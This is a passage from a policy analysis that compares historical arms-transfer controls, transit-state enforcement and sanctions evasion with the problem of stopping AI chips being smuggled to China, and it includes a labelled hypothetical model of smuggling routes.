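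The new law would probably not have covered the Sabres, which were American only in design. Washington told India that it had no control over their manufacture, sale or disposal. In the 1970s the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted that the act did not cover weapons that a buyer made for itself from American technical information, although separate export regulations did. BIS's foreign direct product rule is meant to close the equivalent gap for chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

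Some evidence suggests that the consent rule restrained Iran where the West German promise had not. Richard Helms, the American ambassador in Tehran, looked into Iranian military aid to Pakistan for Henry Kissinger, apparently in 1973. In *Iranian Arms for Pakistan*, he reported that the aid was limited and would probably stay so unless Washington eased its ban on transferring American equipment. One message is weak evidence, but by then the Shah was placing huge orders for American weapons, so he had much more to lose than in 1966.

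Under U.S. law, a country that seriously breaks its promise can lose American credit and, if it uses the weapons for purposes it did not agree to, new sales and deliveries too. Yet since Congress overhauled the law in 1976, neither it nor any president has made the formal finding that triggers these penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. Washington can put pressure on buyers in other ways, so some violators may still have been punished. But this record gives an important ally little reason to fear the penalties in the statute, because the United States would also lose a customer and a partner by imposing them.

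### A veto through the engine

A supplier can have more control over a finished weapon if it made an essential part. Israel built its Kfir fighter around the J79, a General Electric engine that it produced under an American licence. In February 1977 the Carter administration, which wanted to keep advanced weapons out of Latin America, refused to let Israel sell 24 Kfirs to Ecuador.

Israel dropped the sale. It could hardly have hidden 24 fighters in Ecuador, and it needed American weapons and aid far more than it needed this customer. Section 3 exempts some components from the consent rule, but only minor ones in weapons going to a listed group of close American allies, which did not include Ecuador.

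After the veto, Ecuador bought French Mirages instead. The United States could control Israel's sales, but it could not keep Ecuador from getting advanced fighters, because France also made them. The United States dropped its objection under President Reagan, and Ecuador bought a dozen Kfirs in the early 1980s.

Nvidia's position is similar to General Electric's but stronger. A Taiwanese server built around Nvidia chips resembles the Kfir, an Israeli fighter with a General Electric engine. But a Chinese buyer that cannot get such a server has fewer good alternatives than Ecuador had when the United States blocked its purchase of Kfirs.

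### Switzerland and the ammunition for Ukraine

Even a small supplier can stop a much larger buyer from passing on its arms. In 2022 Germany wanted to give Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for the Gepard anti-aircraft vehicle. Germany had promised not to pass the ammunition on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused because its law does not allow arms exports to a country at war and its neutrality requires it to treat both sides alike.

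Germany could have sent the rounds despite the Swiss veto, since Switzerland had no real way to punish its biggest neighbour and many governments would have sympathised. But Germany kept its promise, which suggests that such promises work partly because governments want others to trust theirs. It then had the arms maker Rheinmetall start production in Germany, and Ukraine received the first new rounds in September 2023. The veto delayed the ammunition by more than a year. Switzerland also lost some business, because European customers began to worry that they could not use Swiss weapons as they liked.

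Swiss arms companies asked for looser rules. In December 2025 parliament voted to allow sales to 25 mostly Western countries even if they were at war, and to stop generally requiring them to promise not to pass the weapons on. Opponents then organised a referendum. Strict control over resale makes a supplier less attractive, so a supplier with competitors will be tempted to give up that control. Nvidia has few competitors, so this is less of a danger for chips at present.

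### Forged certificates and broken promises

A supplier's veto works only on buyers who ask for permission, which smugglers do not do. The simplest way around the rule is to forge the end-user certificate. In December 2000, United Nations investigators reported that forged Togolese certificates had been used in the late 1990s for shipments of Bulgarian arms meant for Angolan rebels under a UN embargo. A supplier that checks with the government named on the certificate can catch a forgery.

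Contacting the government does not help if genuine officials signed a false promise, as Iranian officials did in the Sabre case. Calling Company-1 to confirm its order for Super Micro's servers would not have helped either if, as prosecutors say, its own executives were part of the plan.

*Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) is the largest study of where weapons end up that is based on inspecting the weapons themselves. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that works in war zones, examined about 1,800 weapons and 41,000 rounds of ammunition that local forces had recovered from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria over three years. They recorded serial numbers and factory marks, then asked manufacturers and governments who had bought the items.

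Some of the weapons that reached Islamic State came from factories in eastern members of the European Union. The United States and Saudi Arabia bought them, promising not to pass them on, then supplied them to Syrian opposition forces without asking the exporting countries. One anti-tank missile reached Islamic State within two months of leaving the factory. The United States has the strictest consent rule of all, yet it broke its promises to smaller suppliers, which were in no position to punish it.

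The study cannot show how often buyers break such promises, because the investigators examined only what local forces let them see and could trace only some of it to a particular sale. Islamic State had also captured many of its weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies, which no resale rule could have prevented. But the study shows that a supplier can often learn who broke a promise if someone finds the goods and reads the serial numbers. Gigabyte traced its rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer this way.

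### What inspectors find

Governments also check on exported weapons before any are found in the wrong place. The United States does this through two main programmes. Under Blue Lantern, the State Department checks, before or after delivery, arms that American companies sell abroad under licence. Under Golden Sentry, the Defense Department checks weapons that the government itself has sold or given to other countries.

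Blue Lantern makes a few hundred checks a year, against more than 20,000 licence applications. In many years about a quarter of the completed checks have been unfavourable. Officials choose transactions that already look suspicious, and an unfavourable result can mean only that the buyer kept poor records, refused to cooperate or involved a company that the licence did not name, so this figure is not an estimate of the share of American arms exports that buyers divert. The checks are useful mainly for deciding which buyers to refuse next time.

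Golden Sentry has had trouble keeping track of weapons even when the recipient was a friendly government that wanted to help. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the most sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, nearly 40,000 items such as portable missiles and night-vision devices, worth about $1.7 billion in total. Inventories were overdue for about $1 billion worth, or 59%. The report did not find that anyone had diverted the weapons, but it showed that a few officials could not count that many small items on schedule in wartime.

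European programmes are much smaller. Before Germany began such visits, the German peace research institute PRIF argued for them and suggested that customs officers already posted abroad could make them, including in the United Arab Emirates, which it called a common route for goods bound for Iran or Pakistan. Germany made its first visit in 2017, to India, and has since visited only a few countries a year. Its inspectors have generally found the weapons where they should be. That is mildly reassuring, but the government announces its visits and needs the host's consent, so a buyer with something to hide has time to prepare.

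Switzerland gave itself the right to visit buyers and check on exported arms in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades turned up in Syria. The United Arab Emirates had bought them in 2003 and 2004 and given some to Jordan. A visit in 2005 might have revealed that some were missing, but nobody made one, and a photograph exposed the transfer eight years after the sale.

### Dealing with surplus before anyone sells it

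Some governments have decided not to rely on buyers' promises when they dispose of their own old weapons. Switzerland did so after the United Arab Emirates gave Morocco 40 retired howitzers that it had bought from Switzerland in 2004 and promised not to pass on. In 2006 the Swiss government decided that surplus weapons should preferably go back to the country that made them. Otherwise it would sell them only to a short list of trusted countries, or store or scrap them at home.

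Germany applies a similar idea to its customers. Since 2015 it has generally licensed small arms for state buyers outside its circle of allies only on a "new for old" basis, which requires the buyer to destroy the weapons being replaced. A buyer that is expanding its forces and has nothing to replace must promise to destroy the new weapons when it retires them. The supplier has the most leverage just before delivery, and the rule uses it to get the old weapons destroyed. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had agreed in 2000 that destruction was the best way to dispose of surplus small arms.

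Destroying an old rifle is cheap because it is worth little, but an old AI chip could still be valuable. If a five-year-old H100 still sold for $5,000, destroying the 22 million H100-equivalents that the world had at the end of 2025 would waste about $110 billion and deprive universities and small companies of computing power that threatens nobody.

A trade-in would waste much less. Nvidia could offer cloud companies a discount or earlier delivery on new chips if they returned old ones, then resell the old chips to buyers it had checked. Large customers would probably accept, since they already want each new generation as soon as possible. Similarly, Switzerland prefers to return weapons to the country that made them. However, data centres that have stopped buying from Nvidia would have no reason to take part, and their owners are the most likely to sell to a broker.

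### Where chips differ from weapons

Weapons need maintenance, so their owners keep needing parts from the supplier. A jet engine, for example, needs an overhaul after a certain number of flying hours. In October 1966 the United States hoped to use this dependence to influence Pakistan. The State Department was prepared to consider selling Pakistan up to $8 million worth of spare parts if its president, Ayub Khan, would help to limit the arms race with India. Smuggled chips need far less maintenance. If 5% of a data centre's accelerators failed each year and the owner could not replace any, 77% would still work after five years, by which time the chips would be old anyway.

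Nvidia's hold over its customers comes instead from the next generation of chips, because it releases new accelerators much more often than air forces replace their fighters. Nvidia may have a stronger hold over large cloud companies and server makers than Washington had over Iran.

Weapons are also much easier to see than AI chips. India learned within a few months that the Sabres had reached Pakistan, though it was not a party to the sale. Its diplomats could follow the deal, and Pakistan had to keep the jets at airfields. Servers, by contrast, sit in ordinary buildings. Nvidia and critics of Megaspeed have been arguing for more than a year about whether 50,000 processors are missing.

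The larger number of chips makes this worse. The Sabre affair involved 90 aircraft, while hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled. Ukraine's 40,000 sensitive weapons are closer in number, and American inspectors fell behind on inspecting them even though Ukraine was cooperating.

The most important difference is the buyer. Iran was a state that would still need weapons in ten years, so Canada and West Germany could impose some penalty for its broken promise. A front company may need only one delivery and can close as soon as the servers have left, so refusing its next order would not punish it.

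Unlike states, private buyers have owners who can go to prison. Singapore is prosecuting Aperia's executives, whereas no court could have tried the Iranian generals who signed the certificate for the Sabres. But a contract with a front company gives the supplier little control unless the country where the broker lives is willing to act.

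## Can transit states be made to act? Evidence from embargoes and Cold War controls

Usually only the country where a broker lives can arrest that broker, and the United States has spent more than 70 years trying to get other governments to do it. Supporters of pressure on transit states say it works because those governments want something from Washington. They can cite Malaysia, which began to require permits for AI chips under American pressure. Sceptics reply that passing a law is easy, and that many governments either cannot police their ports or earn too much from the trade to want to. Both sides can agree that pressure helps only if a government can stop the trade and can be persuaded to.

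### CoCom and the import certificate

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact's troop numbers, so it relied on better equipment, an advantage it would lose if Moscow could buy the same equipment. By 1990 CoCom's 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

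CoCom was not based on a treaty and made every decision by consensus. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods. For the most sensitive dual-use goods, a member could license a sale to the Soviet bloc only if no other member objected.

To stop goods leaking through each other's territory, the members used import certificates. For example, a West German firm buying a controlled American machine tool would ask its own government for a certificate assuring Washington that the tool would enter West Germany and would not leave again without permission. After the tool arrived, West German officials could issue a delivery verification to confirm it. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explains that this system made the importing country's government responsible for preventing re-export to the Soviet bloc. By contrast,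 an end-user certificate from a private buyer gives the supplier only that buyer's assurance.

The system was weaker outside CoCom. The US Commerce Department required import certificates from some non-members, such as India and Hong Kong. It accepted a statement signed by the buyer from other countries, and required no documents from parts of Central and South America.

Members also disagreed about re-exports. Washington claimed control over American goods wherever they went, but no other member did the same with its own dual-use goods. Canada, France and Britain passed laws to protect their firms from American claims. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Several West European countries that had already signed contracts for the project resisted, and Reagan lifted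 the ban five months later in return for a review of East-West trade. The episode is good evidence that threats work poorly against governments with a large stake in the trade, even allied ones.

### The VAX computers

CIA director William Casey said in the 1980s that American intelligence had identified about 300 firms, in more than 30 countries, that were diverting technology to the Soviet bloc, according to *Moscow's Technology Parasites* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He suggested that most of the goods went through Western Europe.

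The best-known case involved a VAX, a powerful general-purpose computer made by the American company Digital Equipment. A large VAX system left New York legally for South Africa, where it changed owners several times before heading for the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times, 1985). In November 1983, part of it was on the Elgaren, a Swedish container ship due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. American officials alerted West Germany one day before the ship arrived. A Hamburg judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but three appeal judges reversed that decision as the ship's departure approached, according to TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. Customs officers detained the equipment on 9 November, and a month later the US Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, wrote to thank West Germany's finance minister.

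Twelve days after the Hamburg detention, Swedish officials held more of the equipment at the port of Helsingborg, an hour before it was due to leave. Sweden, which was neutral and outside CoCom, then had to work out whether it could send the computer back to the United States, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983).

American investigators blamed the shipments on a West German businessman, Richard Mueller. Washington had put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981, but between 1981 and 1983 he bought two other VAX computers from Digital Equipment's West German subsidiary through a firm he controlled, TIME reported. The American export to South Africa was lawful and the list did not stop Mueller, so the seizures depended on American agents who followed the goods and on officials in two ports who were willing to act within hours. The case shows what a transit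 state can contribute, but also how much depends on luck, since one more hour in Helsingborg or a different panel of judges in Hamburg would have let the equipment through.

American courts sometimes punished the intermediaries too. Another West German, Werner Bruchhausen, received a 15-year sentence for illegally exporting more than $6 million worth of computer and radio equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. His customers already had the equipment when he was sentenced.

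### Easier licences for neutral countries

After such cases Washington tried to bring the neutral countries into the system. CoCom defined five things that a cooperating country should do:

- issue import certificates and delivery verifications;
- control re-exports of goods from CoCom countries;
- control exports of its own goods of the same kinds;
- help with checks on buyers before licensing and after shipment;
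- cooperate on enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

Controlling its own exports was the hardest of these for a neutral country, because it meant joining one side's embargo. Austrian firms instead promised their government that they would respect the conditions attached to foreign goods, and Austria required licences to re-export goods that had arrived under import certificates. It did not apply such controls to Austrian-made goods. Switzerland and Sweden issued ordinances on high-technology exports in December 1985 and February 1986.

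In return, Washington offered easier licensing. Section 5(k) of the American export law, as amended in 1985, gave cooperating countries some of the treatment that CoCom members received. American officials promised to add benefits in stages as each country adopted the five measures, though they often granted several on the same day. By 1990 there were nine possible benefits, but the National Academies judged that only a few had significant value: a higher limit on what distributors could ship without separate licences, exemptions from needing American permission to re-export, and two broad general licences (one not yet in force) that let exporters ship without applying each time.

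| Country | First benefit | Benefits by late 1990 | Of which valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 | 4 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 | 4 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 | 1 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 | 0 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 | 0 |

Finland is the most impressive case. It shared a long border with the Soviet Union, traded heavily with it and was vulnerable to Soviet pressure, yet it met enough of the American terms to do as well as Switzerland. Singapore received two minor benefits in 1987 and nothing more over the next three years.

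The offer had two defects. First, only the United States made it. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted trade with neutral countries, so they had no easier treatment to offer, and they imposed no real penalty on a country that refused to cooperate. Some were also reluctant to negotiate because they disliked asking a foreign government to enforce their rules. Second, the reward lost value because countries that had promised nothing received part of it too. In 1988 Congress widened a general licence for non-communist countries so far that it covered almost all of one of the nine benefits.

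The dates in the table reflect how satisfied Washington was with each country's controls, and are a poor guide to how many computers still reached Moscow.

### Punishing the supplier: Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s a Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for shaping ship propellers, and a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, Kongsberg, supplied the computer controls. The exporters told the Japanese authorities that the machines were simpler models that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company in the deal informed CoCom, and the affair became public in 1987. American officials said the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter, although some experts pointed out that the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

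In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, the supplier itself broke the rules and needed no transit state. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in July 1987, though Toshiba was only the parent of Toshiba Machine, which made the sale. A Japanese court gave two Toshiba Machine employees suspended prison sentences and fined the firm. Japan barred the firm from exporting to communist countries for a year and raised the penalties in its export law. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred federal agencies from buying from their parent companies for the same period.

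The machines had sold for about $17 million, and the parent companies stood to lose far more in the American market. Japan also had a security alliance with the United States to protect. Washington therefore got a stronger response from Tokyo in a few months than it got from most neutral countries in several years. A Malaysian or Singaporean broker with no sales in America and no famous parent company has much less to lose. Still, the case favours targeting suppliers when the evidence against them is clear, as it was here, because they are large, visible and dependent on lawful trade.

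### Naming governments, then sanctioning one

The United Nations faced the hardest version of this problem in Africa, where the transit state's own leaders could be part of the trade. The Security Council had banned arms sales to UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, in 1993, and later banned purchases of its diamonds, but both trades continued. In March 2000 a panel of experts working for the Council's sanctions committee published a report known as the Fowler report, after the committee's chairman, the Canadian ambassador Robert Fowler.

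The panel broke with UN custom by naming sitting heads of state, accusing Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso of helping UNITA obtain weapons in exchange for diamonds. It also named Bulgaria as the source of many of the arms. The governments denied the charges. In April 2000 the Council set up a team to continue the investigation and said it would consider action by November against states that had broken the embargo, but it never took any.

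Publicity had some effect. Togo said it had expelled UNITA's people, and Burkina Faso set up an authority to check its arms imports. But the discovery of the forged Togolese certificates that December weakened part of the case against Togo's government. Publicly accusing a government takes little effort, so the accuser needs good evidence. UNITA's defeat in 2002 was mainly the work of the Angolan army, which killed the group's leader, Jonas Savimbi, that February.

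The Council went further with Liberia. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel group in neighbouring Sierra Leone, received arms and sold diamonds through Liberia. Belgium recorded more than 31 million carats of diamonds arriving from Liberia between 1994 and 1998, or over 6 million a year, although Liberia could mine perhaps 150,000 a year. The same kind of comparison first drew suspicion to Megaspeed.

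In March 2001, the Council passed Resolution 1343, which immediately renewed an arms embargo on Liberia and gave President Charles Taylor's government two months to expel the RUF, stop supporting it and stop importing its diamonds. If Liberia failed, every other country would have to refuse Liberian diamonds and bar senior Liberian officials from entry. The Council was not satisfied, and these measures took effect in May.

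Taylor made partial concessions. He grounded aircraft on Liberia's register, which arms dealers had used as a cover, and said the RUF's members had left the country. But he kept buying weapons. In 2002 more than 200 tonnes of arms reached Liberia from Serbia on a forged Nigerian certificate, according to UN investigators. Sierra Leone's war ended in January 2002, after British troops and a large UN peacekeeping force had intervened, so sanctions can be only part of the reason it ended. The Council added a ban on Liberian timber in 2003, and Taylor resigned that August as rebels closed in on the capital.

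Taylor's government was the hardest kind of transit state to persuade, because the people who would have had to stop the trade were profiting from it, and the Council offered little beyond lifting sanctions. There is no evidence that Malaysia or Singapore resembles Taylor's Liberia. Their governments have prosecuted smugglers or seized shipments, so the neutral countries of the 1980s are a closer comparison.

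### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran a private business selling nuclear technology, with its hub in Dubai. According to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, Khan's associates reportedly met Iranian officials there in 1987 and offered as many as 2,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In 1994 and 1995 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, allegedly sent two containers of centrifuge parts on to Iran for $3 million.

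Tahir had the parts for Libya's order made in Malaysia by a precision-engineering firm known as SCOPE, which sent four shipments to a Dubai trading company in 2002 and 2003. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya, the BBC China, and removed five containers of these parts. Two weeks later, according to the Wisconsin Project, Tahir arranged to send Libya more electrical equipment through Dubai. The seizure had not interrupted the network, which collapsed after Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and Khan confessed in February 2004.

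Malaysian police said SCOPE had not known what the parts were for. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exports of dual-use goods, so it had little to charge anyone with. It instead held Tahir for about four years without trial under a security law. The network had found two countries where selling such parts broke few rules.

In April 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540. President George W. Bush had called for such a measure the previous September, before the seizure, so the Khan case added urgency to an existing proposal. The resolution requires every UN member to have effective controls on the export, transit, transhipment and re-export of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with border checks and penalties. Unlike CoCom's offer to neutral states, it is binding, so a government that complies is obeying the UN and cannot easily be accused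 of siding with Washington.

Its weakness is enforcement. A committee collects reports from governments, but the resolution sets no penalty for failing to act. It encourages countries to draw up control lists but does not provide one, and it invites richer members to help poorer ones build the necessary agencies.

Malaysia took six years to pass a law implementing the UN duty. Its lower house passed the Strategic Trade Act, which covers brokers, transit and transhipment as well as exports, in April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak met President Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington. The timing suggests that Malaysia wanted better relations with the United States, and the UN duty gave it a respectable reason to do what Washington had asked. The act is still in force, and in 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry used its catch-all clause to require permits for AI chips.

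### The list that stayed empty

Dubai faced more direct pressure. Export Law Blog's *BIS to UAE* describes how an American official, Christopher Padilla, complained of an "alarming lack of oversight" in the United Arab Emirates and warned that the United States would act if the country did not adopt export controls within months. In February 2007 he issued the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal *Country Group C*, which would have listed countries as "destinations of diversion concern". BIS would have considered how much trade passed through a country, how weak its controls were and whether it would help intercept shipments. A listed country could expect more licence requirements, stricter reviews and longer delays.

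The UAE acted quickly. On 12 March its economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said she was "very confident" of avoiding the list because of a new export control law her government was writing with the US Commerce Department, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). Within weeks Padilla told American officials that the UAE would not be listed. Burns (2007), quoting the Financial Times, noted that the decision followed the UAE cabinet's approval of a draft of the law. The law took effect in August, and BIS never created the group.

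This is close to an ideal test of whether a threat can produce a law, but the law worked less well in practice. In September 2007 American officials ran a workshop for Emirati agencies and urged them to adopt the European Union's control list, according to a leaked American cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. In 2008 an Iranian business leader in Dubai told The New York Times that the law had had virtually no effect, as Export Law Blog noted. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives heard in 2009 or 2010 that the UAE had still not issued regulations or created an agency to enforce the law, though it had intercepted some shipments and closed some Iranian front companies. According to the FBI, one group obtained more than 105,000 parts between October 2007 and June 2011 and sent them to Iran through a Dubai company.

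The threat probably worked less well than it could have because Washington withdrew it too early. It spared the UAE when the law was still a draft, five months before it passed and at least two years before anyone was in place to enforce it. In the 1980s, by contrast, Washington had tied further benefits for the neutral countries to their progress.

Weak capacity was part of the problem, but the Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* suggests that Dubai also had reasons to avoid strict enforcement. Trade with Iran through its ports was worth 12 billion dirhams in 2001, nearly three times as much as in 1997. Its leaders may also have worried that strict enforcement would end their official non-involvement in the conflict between Washington and Tehran.

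Congress revived the idea in the Iran sanctions act of July 2010, which lets the president designate countries. Under the U.S. Code's *Identification of countries of concern*, the director of national intelligence reports each year on governments believed to be allowing sensitive goods to pass through to Iran. If the president decides that a government allows "substantial diversion", he must designate the country and tell Congress which goods are involved. Within 45 days, exports of those goods to that country need a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The president can delay the licence requirement for 12 months at a time if the government is improving its controls, intercepting goods and enforcing UN resolutions.

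No president had used the power by January 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions*, and it was still unused in February 2025, according to Caves and Lincy's *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production* (2025). The Congressional Research Service says the UAE and some other countries adopted or enforced laws "apparently to avoid designation", so the threat alone may have done some good. But it becomes less credible each year that nobody carries it out.

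Caves and Lincy explain why presidents have not used this designation. It would treat a long-established importer the same as a month-old company with one employee, and presuming refusal of export licenses for a large trading partner such as China would badly hurt American exporters. They propose strict licensing only for buyers with warning signs, such as a recent registration or an address shared with many other firms. Established companies, which have more to lose from American sanctions, would face lighter rules.

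BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for five countries avoids part of this problem because BIS judges each application individually. It is also a milder penalty and so easier to use, and Washington did use it. But the rule exempts buyers according to where their parent company is based. Caves and Lincy would instead look at the buyer's record, which would be fairer to an honest Malaysian bank.

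### Who owes what under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is the broadest attempt to divide these duties among countries. It covers conventional weapons from warships to rifles, but not chips. All parties must refuse to authorise a transfer, including transit, if it would break a UN arms embargo or if they know the weapons would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. Beyond that, a country's duties depend on its role in the transfer.

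| | Exporter | Importer | Transit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | Assess the risks, including diversion, and refuse if the danger of serious abuse is overriding | Give the exporter information on request, such as end-use documents | Regulate transit "where necessary and feasible" |
| Records | Must keep them for at least ten years | Encouraged to keep them | Encouraged to keep them |
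| If it detects diversion | Take appropriate measures | The same | The same |

The exporter has most of the responsibility, and the qualification "where necessary and feasible" lets a transit state decide how much it will do. One practical reason is that officials at a port such as Singapore's, which handles tens of millions of containers a year, can open only a small share of them. Another is that the exporter knows what it is sending and can refuse to ship it.

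The division suits weapons better than AI chips. An arms exporter usually deals with a state that is supposed to keep the goods, and diversion in transit is an exception. With chips, a company in the transit state often buys the servers, signs for them and resells them, so that state's government is best placed to see the resale. The treaty's weak duty to keep records would be a serious gap if applied to chips.

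The treaty also has no inspectors or penalties. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but said in 2019 that it would not become a party.

### Why some governments acted

Governments that acted generally had something to gain and something to lose. Finland and Switzerland gained easier access to American technology, and the UAE avoided being put on a list. Liberia faced punishment and was offered almost nothing. In 2026 Malaysia has a great deal to lose, but Washington has not told it how to earn relief. A schedule of rewards like the one for the neutral countries would suit the chip trade well. Washington could, for instance, grant Malaysia faster licences once it registers chip importers, and drop the licence requirement for approved data centres after a year of successful joint inspections.

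A transit state's capacity to enforce controls depends partly on the information it has. Hamburg's customs officers had one day's notice and seven hours to act, and they succeeded because American agents had already tracked the VAX computer. By their own accounts, Singapore and Malaysia have had much less information. Sharing the names of chip importers would cost Washington much less than paying for new customs officers, though it carries some risk if an official in the receiving country is corrupt.

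Shared interest is harder to create. South Korea needed no persuading to avoid direct trade with communist countries in the 1980s, because it assumed that the goods would end up in North Korea. Malaysia has no comparable quarrel with China and wants to keep Chinese investment. But it could follow the example of Austria, which protected foreign goods on the supplier's behalf without joining an embargo. Malaysia could enforce conditions on American chips and still welcome Chinese companies, which is close to what its prime minister says he wants.

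A common list also makes enforcement easier. CoCom's members argued constantly about what to put on their list, but a customs officer in any member country could look up the same entry. The United States told the UAE to copy the European list for this reason, and Malaysia based its own list on the European one. The United States imposed its limits on AI chips unilaterally, so Malaysia had to rely on a catch-all clause in 2025.

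Washington has also weakened its own case for a common rule. It asks Malaysia to stop H200 chips from leaving for China, but licenses sales of the same chip from the United States to China and collects a tariff on them. A Malaysian official could reasonably conclude that the rule protects American revenue as well as American security.

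## Does trade move to new routes when one is closed?

If Malaysia stopped all unlawful exports of restricted chips, brokers would lose one route but could try Thailand, Vietnam or India. If switching were easy, almost as many chips would reach China as before. A government with few inspectors would then do better to put its controls at a point that every route shares, such as the chip designer or the banks that handle the payments. The 2025 paper *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* cites the usual name for this tendency of trade to move to new routes, the "balloon effect", so called because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another.

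People who favour pressing particular countries or brokers doubt that smugglers can switch routes so easily. A new route needs a front company that suppliers trust, a freight firm willing to relabel boxes and officials who do not look closely, and it can carry only a limited number of servers. If switching is hard, the price of a smuggled server in China should jump when a route closes, whereas it should hardly change if switching is easy.

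### A simple model of smuggling routes

The numbers in this example are invented. A server costs $300,000 at the lawful price, and smugglers can bring it to China by three routes, which cost $60,000, $75,000 and $90,000 per server in freight, false papers and brokers' fees. Competition between smugglers keeps the price in China down to the lawful price plus the cost of the cheapest route:

$300,000 + $60,000 = $360,000

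The table compares a crackdown on the cheapest route with a check that adds $40,000 to the cost of each of the three routes. The assumed price elasticity is −1.5, meaning a 1% rise in price lowers sales by about 1.5%.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Price in China | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new enforcement | $60,000 | $75,000 | $90,000 | $360,000 | |
| Route A costs twice as much | $120,000 | $75,000 | $90,000 | $375,000 | −6% |
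| Every route costs $40,000 more | $100,000 | $115,000 | $130,000 | $400,000 | −15% |

Doubling the cost of Route A, or closing it altogether, would raise the price by only $15,000, because smugglers would switch to Route B.

Seizures work in a similar way. If officers seize one server in ten, smugglers have to buy and ship ten to deliver nine:

Cost per delivered server = $360,000 ÷ (1 − 0.10) = $400,000

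A 10% seizure rate on every route therefore has the same effect as the $40,000 check. If only Route A had seizures, smugglers would switch to Route B at any rate above 4%, because a 4% rate raises Route A's cost per delivered server from $360,000 to $375,000, the same as Route B's. The Malaysian airport seizures of 2026 came to less than 0.2% of the estimated trade, which would add at most about $700 to the cost of a server.

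The model so far assumes that each route can carry any number of servers. Suppose instead that each can carry 3,000 a year and that buyers want exactly 9,000 at $390,000. All three routes are then full, and Route C, the most expensive, sets the price. If a government closes any one of them, only 6,000 servers can get through, and the price has to rise until buyers want no more than that:

$390,000 × (6,000 ÷ 9,000)^(−1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ $511,000

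Sales fall by a third, far more than with the $40,000 check. But smugglers on the remaining routes now earn at least $120,000 per server above their costs, so others have a strong reason to open new routes. When capacity is limited, closing a route works well at first but less well as new routes open.

Checking every route also costs lawful buyers money. Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power on Epoch's central estimate, or roughly one smuggled server for every 32 lawful ones. If the check costs every buyer $40,000 a server, lawful buyers together pay about $1.3 million in checks for each smuggled server. Because the check prevents only 15% of smuggled sales, they pay about $8.5 million for each server it keeps out of China.

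A universal check is therefore worthwhile only if it costs honest buyers much less than it costs smugglers. A visit to the buyer's data centre can meet this condition, because an honest buyer already has one and a smuggler has to build or fake one. If the visit cost honest buyers $1,000 a server and still added $40,000 to the smugglers' costs, the cost of keeping one server out would fall to about $210,000.

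### Russia's imports since 2022

Sanctions on Russia are the largest recent test of whether trade moves to new routes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and others banned exports to Russia of electronics, machinery and other goods that could help its army. China and Turkey imposed no sanctions.

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito 2026) compared the EU's exports of about 5,200 types of goods to some 230 destinations between 2019 and 2024. The embargoes cut direct exports of the banned goods to Russia by an estimated 73%, and by an estimated 93% for the "high-priority" goods most useful in weapons, such as microelectronics and navigation equipment.

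New routes emerged within two to four months of the sanctions on Russia, according to *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024). The paper studies monthly exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. It simultaneously compares exports before and after the sanctions, sanctioned goods with other goods, and these three countries with the rest of the world. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 20% to 45%. The comparison with other goods removes the effect of a general boom in trade with the three countries, which would raise exports of all goods.

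About half of the abnormal exports never reached their declared destination. A truck would leave the EU with papers for Kyrgyzstan but drive into Russia, so European customs recorded an export and Kyrgyz customs recorded no import. Goods worth more than $2 billion went missing this way in each of 2022 and 2023.

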